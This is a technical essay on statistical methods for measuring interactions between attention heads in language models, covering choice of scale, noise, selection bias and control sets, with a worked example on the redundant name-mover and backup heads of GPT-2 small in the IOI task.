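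Epidemiologists draw the same distinction between additive and multiplicative interaction. Suppose a disease has a risk of 1% with no exposure, 2% with one exposure, 5% with another and 10% with both. The exposures interact on the additive scale, because their separate increases of 1 and 4 points would give only 6%. They don't interact on the multiplicative scale, because one doubles the risk and the other multiplies it by five, whether or not the other exposure is present. Multiplicative effects are additive in logarithms, so choosing between these scales amounts to choosing between probability and log probability. Starting from −4 logits, A multiplies the probability by 6.6 alone but by only 4.2 when B is present, so the pair is super-additive in probability and sub-multiplicative. If one factor reverses the direction of another's effect, the interaction appears on both scales. Vaidvanathan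 and colleagues cite a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which drinking alcohol increased infection in younger people and reduced it in older ones.

### Logits or task success

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are closer to the mechanism than probabilities are, and they trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. They argue this because a head that always writes −1 to the logit of a repeated name adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary" whatever the other heads do, while its effect on the probability depends on all of them. An interaction that exists only in probability comes from the final conversion of logits into probabilities, after the last component has written its output, so it is not evidence that one component uses another's output.

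But users see the answers a model gives, and a developer deciding whether to delete two components needs to know how often the model will then fail. If deleting either one is harmless and deleting both ruins the output, the network has a safety margin, even if the two effects simply add on the logit scale. Heimersheim and Nanda themselves accept accuracy for confirming a circuit, as opposed to finding one, because it is in some sense the metric researchers care about. It seems right to use logits for claims about mechanism and task success for predicting how an intervention will affect performance.

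The logit difference can also make a component's standalone effect look helpful when the patch has only damaged the model. Such damage pushes the output towards uniform, so if the corrupted run favours "John", the logit difference shifts towards "Mary". Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem, because the shift comes from a fall in the "John" logit.

Logits are not exactly additive in the components' outputs either. Later layers respond to earlier ones, which is the dependence the test is meant to find, but the final normalisation also rescales the residual stream according to its size. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 4 and is perpendicular to the direction that favours "Mary", two heads each write 3 along that direction, and normalisation divides by the total length. One head alone gives a score of 3/5 = 0.60, and both together give 6/√52 = 0.83. Each head's standalone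 effect is therefore 0.60 and its leave-one-out effect is 0.83 − 0.60 = 0.23, although neither head responds to the other. Because normalisation can produce some apparent self-repair, a leave-one-out effect modestly below the standalone effect in logits doesn't by itself identify a backup.

### Reporting the result

A researcher can save the logits from each of the four runs and calculate several scores from them with almost no extra computation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this in a patching study of the confidence that models express in words. It calculates recovery separately for the logit difference, the stated confidence and the share of trials in which the top token changes.

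At least two of the scales should differ in curvature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) checked under both cross-entropy and KL divergence that the most important autoencoder features failed to recur between training runs. Using those two measures is a sensible check on a ranking but would be a weak check on an interaction, because both exaggerate joint damage when a confident model's logits drop. Logit difference and probability make a better pair, with accuracy added if the claim is about task success.

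The researcher should then plot all four scores, with component i replaced or intact on the horizontal axis and one line for each state of the other components. A second plot swaps the roles. If the lines cross in either plot by more than the measurement error, no increasing change of scale can remove the interaction. If they only touch, the researcher should check that the equal scores are not at a floor or ceiling. If they neither cross nor touch, the researcher should claim synergy only if the interaction has the same sign on both scales, or state a reason for preferring one scale. In the opening example, it would be accurate to call the effect "synergistic in probability from a baseline of 2%", but not just "synergistic".

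## Separating a real gap from noise, selection and averaging

A score averaged over a finite set of prompts has some error, and the gap combines the errors of four such scores. Suppose a researcher estimates each score from a separate set of n prompts, and the score has variance σ² across prompts. Each mean then has variance σ²/n. A standalone or leave-one-out effect is the difference between two means, so its variance is 2σ²/n. The gap is the difference between these two effects, so its variance is 4σ²/n.

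The gap is also often smaller than the effects. A gap half the size of an effect requires eight times as many prompts to be the same number of standard errors from zero. The doubled variance accounts for a factor of two, and the halved size accounts for a factor of four because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts. A gap a quarter of the size requires 32 times as many.

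### Running all four conditions on the same prompts

Much of the variation comes from the prompts, since some produce a high logit difference in every condition. If the researcher runs all four conditions on each prompt and calculates one gap per prompt, any shift common to all four scores cancels. For example, if each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the average gap falls from 4σ²/n to 0.4σ²/n. When the replacement values come from randomly drawn prompts, all four runs should use the same draw so that this noise can cancel too.

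Pairing can also increase the variance of the gap. The gap adds the scores with both parts intact and with neither, and subtracts the two scores with just one. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* proves that pairing reduces the variance only if the four covariances between scores of opposite sign sum to more than the two between scores of the same sign. Suppose that on half the prompts the score is 1 with both parts or neither and 0 with just one, and that on the other half these scores are reversed. The gap is then +2 or −2, with a variance of 4 per prompt, whereas four independent samples would give a variance of 1. Pairing is still worthwhile here, because independent samples would not show that every prompt has a large gap.

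In the paper's XOR task, sharing samples raised the variance slightly, with the unpaired variance 0.86 times the paired one. Sharing samples reduced the variance for all 45 pairs among ten IOI heads, by a median factor of 886. That figure overstates the benefit of shared prompts, because the unpaired baseline also drew a different set of other intact heads for each score.

With one gap per prompt, a 95% interval is the average gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *iLOCO* (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) proves that intervals of this kind are valid in large samples for interactions between a model's input features, measured by refitting the model without those features. The proof requires independent samples, so a hundred prompts with twenty random replacements each count as only a hundred observations, and prompts built from a few templates may count as fewer.

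The number of prompts needed depends on how much the effects vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of the connections between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Suppose both effects of a component average about 1 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of 0.71, so it takes 200 prompts for a gap of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero. Even with that many prompts, about half of all repetitions of the experiment would measure a gap of less than two standard errors.

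Researchers can also measure the noise directly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how much two measurements of the same circuit can differ when only the test set of 200 prompts changes. It uses this noise floor to decide whether a circuit really performs worse on a different kind of prompt. The same procedure works for a gap between leave-one-out and standalone effects.

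### Selecting components creates false gaps

Researchers often rank components on one measurement, keep the top few and then compare their standalone and leave-one-out effects. Suppose 100 components all have a standalone effect and a leave-one-out effect of exactly 1, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking by measured standalone effect favours components with large positive errors. The top ten average about 2.75, because the top tenth of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their measured leave-one-out effects average about 1, because those errors are independent of the ranking. The average gap is about −1.75, which looks like strong redundancy even though every true gap is zero.

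Ranking by leave-one-out effect instead creates false synergy of the same size. Since most methods for finding circuits use noising, this error is likely when someone tests the members of a newly found circuit on the prompts that identified them. The bias is smaller when the components' true effects differ. If the true effects in the example had a standard deviation of 2, the false gap would be about −0.8.

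Selecting components on one set of prompts and measuring both effects on another removes the false gap. Rerunning the selected components on the original prompts with the same replacements doesn't help, because the network is deterministic and returns the same scores. Even on held-out prompts, components with a truly high standalone effect may have more negative gaps than the average component, so the gaps of the selected components shouldn't be generalised to the whole network.

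The selection may also change with the prompts. When Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on resampled datasets, pairs of the resulting circuits shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Part of this instability comes from the fast gradient approximations they used, which varied more between prompts than the exact effects did.

### When averaging hides the interaction

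Suppose A and B form an AND relation on half the prompts and an OR relation on the other half:

| Prompts | Standalone effect of A | Leave-one-out effect of A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND half | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR half | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The averages are the same as for two independent components that each contribute 0.5 on every prompt. Adding prompts only narrows the interval around zero. The researcher should therefore plot the gap for each prompt and report the mean absolute gap, which is 1 here and 0 for independent components.

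In a model that predicts medical insurance charges, the gap for smoking averaged +$7,198 among smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and −$8,804 among those below 30. Much of both would cancel in an average over all smokers, so Oh reports the mean absolute interaction.

Language models may show the same problem when prompts have different wordings. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by prompt template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A component could therefore interact with different components under different templates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the IOI circuit matches the full model on average but not on many individual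 prompts. The circuit recovers more of the logit difference when the repeated name comes first in the sentence. Gaps should therefore be broken down by template and name order before averaging.

Random noise inflates the mean absolute gap. A fixed replacement value gives an exact gap for each prompt, but random replacements add noise. If the true gap is zero and the noise is normal with standard deviation s, the mean absolute gap will be about 0.8s, however many prompts the researcher uses. One solution is to measure each prompt's gap twice, with separately drawn replacements, and multiply the two results. Because the two errors are independent, they average out, and the mean product across prompts estimates the mean squared gap, which is 1 in the table's example.

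Labelling individual cases as synergistic or redundant is also risky. When Oh labelled features separately for each random background row and took the majority label, the results matched labels from the true function in only 42–52% of cases. Averaging over the rows before labelling, resampling them to estimate the error and ignoring small effects raised agreement to 95%.

### Ratios with small denominators

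Some studies divide synergy by the expected effect, meaning the sum of the separate effects. This becomes unstable when the expected effect is close to zero. Suppose the joint effect is exactly 0.30 and the expected effect is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08. These invented estimates all lie within two standard errors:

| Expected effect | Synergy | Synergy divided by expected effect |
|---|---|---|
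| 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 14 |
| −0.06 | 0.36 | −6 |

The difference stays positive and varies by a factor of three, while the ratio ranges from −6 to 14. The ratio is especially unstable in removal experiments on redundant components, because removing each component separately has little effect. For a pure OR pair, the separate effects are zero, so the ratio is undefined.

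Wu and colleagues found the same instability in a common measure of circuit quality, which divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect and takes the result's distance from 1. On one prompt, this distance was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. The ratios tended to be worst on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, even though the absolute errors tended to be smaller there.

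It also matters whether the researcher averages before or after dividing, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows for the IOI circuit. For example, suppose the full model scores 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 1. The circuit recovers 75% and 200% of the full model's score, an average of 138%, but dividing the average scores gives 89%. Reporting synergy in the units of the score is safer. A researcher who needs a common scale can divide by one number for all prompts, such as the average difference between the clean and corrupted scores.

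### Why joint effects need control sets

Researchers should compare super-additive damage with the damage from random sets of components of the same size, as Gong and colleagues did for the name movers and their backups. The random components should preferably come from the same layers as the components being tested.

Comparing a group of important heads with the same number of randomly chosen heads can mislead, because most randomly chosen heads have little effect. Suppose the damage from removing heads is x + x², where x is the total disturbance to the network, whichever heads cause it. If ten important heads each add 0.1 to x, removing one does 0.11 damage and removing all ten does 2, which is 1.82 times the sum of their separate effects. For ten minor heads that each add 0.01, the ratio is only 1.09. The important heads look like a special group, although no head in either set replaces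 another.

A damage-matched control corrects for this by using other components whose joint removal does about as much damage. In the example, any ten heads with a disturbance of 0.1 each would also give 1.82, so the important heads would no longer stand out. The control should be matched on joint damage because redundant components do little damage separately, so matching on separate damage would compare them with heads that hardly matter. In a small circuit, few other heads may do enough damage, so the control sets would have to combine important heads with different roles.

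Judging whether a result is unusual requires several control sets rather than one. If the target set has a larger excess than each of 19 random sets, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

### Counting the comparisons

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triplets. If no pair interacted, testing every pair at the 5% level would still flag about 515 as significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 10,296 pairs, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.57 standard errors, so an interaction of a given size needs more than five times as many prompts to reach it. Testing every pair with each combination of three replacement values and two output scales increases the number of tests to 61,776.

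Splitting the prompts in half allows a less strict correction for multiple tests. The researcher can screen all the pairs on one half, then test the 20 most promising on the other half and correct for only those 20 tests, which gives a threshold of about 3.02 standard errors. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those reported. This suits a search for candidates better than a claim about one particular pair.

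Repeating the experiment with different random seeds, which determine the prompts and replacements drawn, shows whether the result depends on one sample. Five repeats are too few to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because an exact two-sided signed-rank test on five values can't give a p-value below 0.0625. These seeds don't change the network, so a claim about how such networks generally work requires separately trained models. Results can differ between training runs, as they did for the sorting transformers.

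### A minimum report

The following invented example reports the removal of two heads, A and B, from an otherwise intact network:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Mean logit difference in the four conditions | intact 3.5; A removed 3.3; B removed 3.2; both removed 2.0 |
| Interaction with paired 95% interval | −1.0 (−1.12 to −0.88), from 300 prompts |
| Variation between prompts | mean absolute interaction 1.2; −1.4 for one name order and −0.6 for the other |
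| Size-matched controls | 200 random pairs from the same layers; 95% between −0.1 and +0.1 |
| Damage-matched controls | 40 pairs with joint damage of 1.3 to 1.7; 95% between −0.4 and +0.2 |
| Selection | one of 20 pairs shortlisted from 10,296 on separate prompts; significant after correction for 20 tests |
| Repeated seeds | five new samples of prompts and replacements; −1.07 to −0.94 |

The four means matter most because they let a reader recalculate both effects, check the sign convention and see whether any score is close to its floor. The paired interval has to be calculated from the scores on individual prompts, since the four means and their separate standard errors don't show how strongly the scores vary together.

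## Finding the partners and the kind of interaction

Because the gap treats everything except one component as a single unit, a gap of −0.5 for a name mover could come from one backup head or from ten. To find the partners, a researcher has to remove or supply particular sets of components, and the cost depends on how many sets need a run of their own. These are the counts for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, for one prompt and one choice of replacement values:

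| Measurement | Runs |
|---|---|
| One head and one suspected group | 4 |
| Every other head, before and after removing a fixed group of three | 284 |
| Both effects of every head, then every pair among the 12 heads with the largest gaps | 356 |
| Every subset of 10 chosen heads | 1,024 |
| Every pair, removed from the intact network | 10,441 |
| Every subset of the IOI circuit's 26 heads | about 67 million |

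### Testing a suspected group

To test whether head i interacts with a group K, compare the scores of the intact network and of the network without i, without K and without both. If removing i does more damage once K is gone, K probably contains substitutes for i. If it does less damage, and the checks for floors and shared pathways rule out those explanations, K may contain something i depends on.

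Finding the responsible members of K takes more care when they are redundant. If i has two complete backups and the researcher tests each half of K separately, one backup may land in each half. Neither half then shows an interaction, because the backup in the other half still produces the behaviour. A better test starts with i and all of K removed, then restores the members of K one at a time. Restoring either backup brings back the behaviour, while restoring an irrelevant member changes nothing. This takes one more run per member and finds only partners that the researcher included in K.

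### Re-measuring every component after a removal

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find backup components without a list of suspected ones. The researcher chooses only a primary set, the components whose backups they want to find, and every other component is a candidate.

1. Run the intact network and save its logits.
2. Remove each candidate alone and record how the logits change from step 1.
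3. Remove the whole primary set together and save the logits.
4. Remove the primary set and each candidate in turn, and record how the logits change from step 3.
5. For each candidate, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by this growth.

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact network. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, since it leaves the probabilities the same. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the prompts don't need labels.

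The subtraction in step 5 separates backups from components that always matter. A backup has a small effect at first and a large one after the primary set is removed. A component that works only through the primary set shows the opposite pattern, so the bottom of the ranking should contain candidates for synergy, although Gong and colleagues use only the top. The ranking compares the sizes of effects, not their directions, so a head whose harm grows also ranks high, and a head that switches from helping to doing equal harm shows no growth. Checking each selected head's effect on the behaviour score catches the first of these errors.

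The second state is needed to detect dormant backups. To prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can miss them, Gong and colleagues construct a network whose output is

q + (1 − q)b

Here q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1 unless the researcher ablates the backup. A third component also has an activation of 1, but it doesn't appear in the formula.

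| Also removed | Output with the primary set | Output without it |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| the backup | 1 | 0 |
| the irrelevant component | 1 | 1 |

While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. The backup and the irrelevant component then have the same activation, gradient (zero) and ablation effect (zero). Any score calculated from those three measurements is therefore the same for both, and the two components differ only in the second column of outputs.

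The proof covers scores that treat each component in isolation, but it doesn't rule out intact-network scores that compare a candidate with the primary set or use knowledge of the task. Two of these do well on the IOI circuit. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varies with that of the name movers separates the backups with an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to the correct name gives 0.96. Real backups evidently show signs in the intact network that the constructed backup does not.

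### How well the ranking recovers known backups

In the main test, the primary set was the three name movers, and the targets were the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. Chance performance would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
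| Growth, counting only interactions with one name mover at a time | 0.927 |
| Growth, as in step 5 | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two effects instead of their difference | 0.984 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing two states. When Gong and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the gradient-based score, its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938. The version that counts only pairs needs twice as many runs because it removes each name mover separately with every candidate. It still misses interactions involving two or three name movers. The ratio did best, but its advantage over the difference was not statistically significant, and the ratio is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

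An AUC of 0.941 still leaves many false leads when there are only eight documented backup heads to find. Four of the top eight heads were documented backups, as were six of the top twenty. Some of the others may be undocumented backups.

The labels could be biased, since Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by knocking out the name movers. Gong and colleagues built a second set of targets without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and copy it but contribute little in the intact network, and found five, three of them documented backups. Growth recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983, while the intact ablation effect scored 0.444, slightly worse than chance. The backups also all sit in the last three layers, so a preference for late heads could have inflated the result, but growth still scored 0.909 among only the heads in those layers.

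Recovering the backup heads depends on which heads are removed, not just on how badly their removal disturbs the network. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triplets for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and overall change in logits. Using these triplets as primary sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40 for the same eight backups. Removing four unrelated heads along with the true name movers gave an AUC of 0.74, lower than removing the name movers alone. A researcher therefore has to know the primary set before looking for its backups.

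Rescaling by the normalisation layers doesn't explain most of the growth either. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors at their values from the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983.

Showing that the selected heads carry the repair is harder. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze eight other heads at their intact outputs so that they could not respond to the removal. Freezing the top eight heads by growth lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. But freezing eight heads chosen by the gradient-based score lowered it by 1.36, even though none was a documented backup, so a large drop in this test doesn't identify a backup. In another test, they removed the name movers together with the selected heads and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups.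 The two logit differences were 0.99 apart for the heads selected by growth and 1.24 apart for random heads, a modest advantage. The advantage was clearer in the output distributions, where the KL divergence was 0.17 for the heads selected by growth and 0.47 for random heads.

The evidence from other models is weaker because they have no documented backups. Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads helped complete an induction circuit in eight models from six families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The selected heads did better than the same number of random heads in all eight models. They did better than each model's own next induction heads, a harder control, in five of the eight. Growth had a positive rank correlation with the repair measured by freezing in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of attention head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Growth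 is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but these results don't support treating a high rank as proof of repair.

### Searching pairs and larger sets

Searching all pairs doesn't require a suspected group or a primary set. It takes a lot of compute but is sometimes feasible. Gong and colleagues ran conditional co-ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, in six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts. At that speed, removing each of the 523,776 pairs would take about 26 hours, and removing every triplet would take about a year.

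Oh uses two stages to reduce the number of measurements needed for input features. Oh first ranks each feature by the mean absolute gap between its leave-one-out and standalone effects, then measures pairs only among the top 12. For GPT-2 small, this would require 290 runs for the gaps and 66 more for the pairs. The first stage can miss a component whose interaction terms cancel, as in the majority vote, or a dormant backup that has no effect in either measurement.

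The result of a pair search also depends on which other components are present. In the parity example, adding pairs of bits to an empty set reveals no interaction. Removing pairs from the full set reveals an interaction of 1/2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1/2 for each pair, because the third bit is still present. Searching in both contexts doubles the compute but catches interactions that appear in only one of them.

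Interaction indices average over contexts, but they differ in how they assign an effect that needs three components. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* proves this for the parity of three bits, measuring the network's expected output. If any bit is missing, the expected output is 1/2. With all three bits, it is the parity, 1 or 0. The three-way term is therefore +1/2 or −1/2, and the single and pairwise terms are zero. Indices that keep effects at the level where they arise, such as Shapley–Taylor computed up to triplets, give every pair a score of 0. The Shapley interaction index spreads the three-way effect over the pairs, giving each +1/4 or −1/4, depending on the parity.

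Reading these signs as synergy and redundancy would mean describing the same mechanism in opposite ways on different inputs. The sign changes because the score is the raw output. If the score is instead the reduction in squared error, the Shapley interaction index is +1/4 for every input. The example shows a problem with stopping at pairs, not with interaction terms in general, because the three-way term contains the whole effect.

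When there are too many subsets to test, a researcher can score a random sample and fit interaction terms to the results. A model with a term for each of 144 heads and each pair of heads has 10,441 unknowns, including the constant, so sampling saves runs only if most terms are zero. Oh cites Butler and colleagues (2025) for extending this kind of sparse search to large language models.

Interaction terms can be sparse or dense depending on whether the sets list the components that are kept or those that are removed. Suppose any one of eight heads is enough for the behaviour. If the sets list the heads that keep their activations, all 255 non-empty subsets have a non-zero term. If they list the removed heads, only the set of all eight does, because removing fewer does no damage. The reverse holds when all eight heads are necessary. A sparse search for backups should therefore index sets by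 the components removed, and a sparse search for joint requirements should index them by the components kept.

### Substitution or gating

Knowing the partner and the sign of the interaction still leaves the kind of interaction open. The following table compares two functions of two inputs. For each, "present" means that an input takes its value from the instance under study, and "absent" means that it takes its value from the background:

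| | OR at (1, 1), background (0, 0) | AND at (1, 0), background (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither input present | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first present | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second present | 1 | 0 |
| Both present | 1 | 0 |
| Standalone effect of the first input | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of the first input | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | −1 | −1 |
| Effect of the second input without the first | 1 | 0 |

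The OR case is substitution, and the AND case is gating because the second input is off in the instance, so the first has nothing to combine with. The two cases differ only in the last row. Averaging the pair scores over random backgrounds doesn't distinguish them, since Oh shows that both averages equal −0.25.

Oh's labels combine this remaining effect with the standalone and leave-one-out effects. Each feature gets the first label in the table whose rule applies:

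| Label | Rule | Example for x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | both effects are negligible | a function that doesn't contain x₁ |
| standalone | the two effects are nearly equal | x₁ + x₂ |
| reversed | neither effect is negligible, and their signs differ | 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂, with x₂ above 0.8 |
| amplified | the leave-one-out effect is larger in size | x₁ AND x₂, both on |
| redundant | the remaining features reproduce at least half of the lost effect | x₁ OR x₂, both on |
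| gated | none of the above | x₁ AND x₂, with only x₁ on |

An effect is negligible if it is at most a tenth of the output's standard deviation across the background data. The two effects are nearly equal if they differ by no more than that amount or by no more than a tenth of the larger effect.

Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks fitted to functions with known structure. Overall accuracy was 86–88%, with at least 97% for the amplified, reversed and standalone cases, so most of the errors were in the redundant and gated cases. A classifier that used only the signs and sizes of interaction values reached about 50%. Adding the identity of the partner feature and the sign of that feature's own effect to its inputs raised its accuracy to 91–94%. Identifying the partner first is therefore worth the extra runs when the choice between redundant and gated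 matters.

The cutoff for a negligible effect mattered much more than the method of estimating the effects. Setting the cutoff at a hundredth of the standard deviation instead of a tenth lowered agreement with the labels from the true function from 95% to between 60% and 70%, because the fitted models contain many small, spurious interactions. Oh also applied the same rules to Shapley-based values, using the summed attribution of all other features as the remaining effect, and the best version reached 88–91%.

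These accuracies apply to input features and may not be the same for heads. Removing a head can change what later heads write, whereas replacing one input doesn't change the others. The effect of the remaining heads therefore includes any repair by later heads. This works for the redundant label, which describes what the rest of the network can do without the head. The inactive label is less reliable because it would apply to dormant backups and all three members of the majority vote.

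### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* uses every context instead of the two extremes. It measures a component's contribution in each possible combination of the others and derives three quantities:

unique part U = lowest contribution

redundant part R = standalone effect − lowest contribution

synergistic part S = highest contribution − standalone effect

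The three parts add up to the highest contribution. Under AND, a component contributes 0 alone and 1 when its partner is present, so U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1. Under OR, it contributes 1 alone and 0 when its partner is present, so U = 0, R = 1 and S = 0. Each bit in the parity example has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2.

The leave-one-out effect is one of the contributions, so the gap lies between −R and S. The decomposition can therefore show an interaction that cancels out in the gap. In the majority vote, each component contributes 0 alone, 1 with either one of the others, and 0 with both. Its gap is 0, but S is 1. R is 0 even though the third member of a majority is superfluous, because R measures only how far the contribution falls below its standalone level. Finding a component's partners requires repeating the calculation for pairs, because the three parts don't show which components it interacts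 with.

The paper applies the method to ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small, measuring the logit difference for all 1,024 subsets with mean ablation. The quantity v(∅) − v({h}) is the standalone effect of head h when the other nine are ablated. This follows from the definitions in the appendix, where the sets list the heads that keep their activations and v is a loss, the negative of the logit difference. The main text suggests a leave-one-out effect instead, because it equates the quantity with the usual patching score for a single head under mean ablation.

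The results fit this reading. S-inhibition heads have positive values, as expected if supplying them helps. One name mover's value also changes from −0.05 to −0.53 when the study expands from 10 to 26 heads, whereas the effect of removing it from the intact network wouldn't depend on how many other heads were studied. The distinction matters when reusing the definitions, because if the sets listed ablated heads and the contributions measured damage, an AND pair would come out as redundant and an OR pair as synergistic.

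Here are five of the ten heads, with L9H6 standing for head 6 in layer 9:

| Head | Role | Standalone effect | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| L10H0 | name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |

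The paper's main claim is that activation patching misses heads such as L10H0 and L9H9, which have small or negative standalone effects but large synergistic parts. This is true of denoising, where a name mover gets little useful input if the S-inhibition heads aren't working. But noising wouldn't necessarily miss these heads, because the standalone effect doesn't measure the damage from removing a head.

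Most of L9H6's large redundant part, R, also measures a change in the sign of its contribution rather than the backup behaviour the paper links it to. If other heads merely replaced L9H6, its contribution would fall from 0.15 to 0, giving R = 0.15. It falls to −1.21, so the head does harm in some context. The problem is worse for the negative name movers in the 26-head version. One of them, L10H7, has a standalone effect of +1.05 and a lowest contribution of −2.02, which gives it the largest R of any head, 3.07. In Oh's terms, these cases look more like reversals than redundancy.

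For pairs, the paper averages the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy over the pairs with the same roles:

| Roles, ten-head study | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |

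The first three rows match the circuit. Previous-token heads feed induction heads, which feed S-inhibition heads, while duplicate-token and induction heads provide the same signal by different routes. The last two rows contradict the paper's statement that pairs with the same role are mainly redundant, since synergy is larger in both. With all 26 heads included, redundancy is slightly larger in both rows, so the balance depends on which other heads are included. The paper also reports that the largest difference between synergy and redundancy for any single pair is about 0.19, which is impossible if four pairs average 0.38 as in the table, so the signs of the pair results are more trustworthy than their sizes.

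### What extremes do to noise

Taking the highest and lowest of many measurements exaggerates interactions. With ten components, each one has 512 contexts. Suppose a component contributes the same amount in all of them, and each measured contribution has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest of the 512 measurements will be about 0.30 too high and the lowest about 0.30 too low. The component then appears to have a synergistic part of 0.30 and a redundant part of 0.30, although it interacts with nothing. Averaging R and S over repeated experiments doesn't remove the bias, because the errors inflate both in each experiment.

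*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* gives worst-case error bounds. If every score is within ε of its true value, U is within 2ε, and R and S are within 4ε. The gap is also within 4ε, but that bound requires only four scores to be accurate instead of 1,024. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing that accuracy for all 1,024 scores takes about twice as many random replacements per score as guaranteeing it for four.

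Noise of this kind probably had little effect on the ten-head results. The mean replacements were fixed, every subset used the same prompts, and some averages in the pair table are 0.000, which large independent errors would have pushed well above zero. Noise is a greater risk when the replacements are random or each subset uses separate prompts. Testing only a sample of contexts can instead make R and S too small, because the sample may miss the true extremes.

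A researcher can avoid the upward bias by finding the extreme contexts on half of the prompts and measuring the contributions on the other half, as when selecting components. Reporting which context produced each extreme also helps, because a head's synergy that appears only after six particular heads are removed may reflect the damaged network more than the intact one.

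## A worked case: the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small

The three name movers, heads L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, copy "Mary" to the output in the IOI task. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by knocking out all three heads together. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over prompts in which no name repeats, then measured how strongly each remaining head's direct contribution to the output favoured "Mary" over "John". The backups are the eight heads outside the circuit's other groups that passed a threshold of 2%.

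Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues called the cutoff arbitrary, and that the eight heads behave differently from one another. Four attend to the correct name and copy it, like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and write both. One attends mainly to the first "John" and writes in favour of "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it. The cutoff applied to each head's effect after the knockout, not to how much that effect had grown, so a head could pass without responding to the loss of the name movers.

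### Joint damage

Gong and colleagues measured the damage by setting heads to zero. The intact logit difference is 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowers it by only 0.28. The losses from removing each of the eleven heads separately (the three name movers and the eight backups) sum to 0.67, but removing all eleven together lowers the logit difference by 1.30, 1.9 times as much. This super-additive damage is evidence of redundancy in the replacement sense.

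For a random set of eleven heads, the damage was roughly additive. This control matches the number of heads but not the damage they do, so other equally important heads might show a similar excess.

The excess is 1.30 − 0.67 = 0.63, and other measurements in the paper show roughly where it comes from. Removing one backup has an average effect of 0.046 in the intact network and 0.102 once the name movers are gone. Across the eight backups, these individual effects sum to about 0.37 and 0.82. Removing all eight together after the name movers has a further effect of 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02.

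| Source of the excess | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Backups matter more without the name movers | 0.82 − 0.37 | +0.45 |
| Backups cover for one another | 1.02 − 0.82 | +0.20 |
| Name movers cover for one another | 0.28 − (0.67 − 0.37) | −0.02 |

Most of the redundancy is between the name movers and their backups, and there is little sign that the three name movers replace each other. This split is approximate because the figures come from separate experiments.

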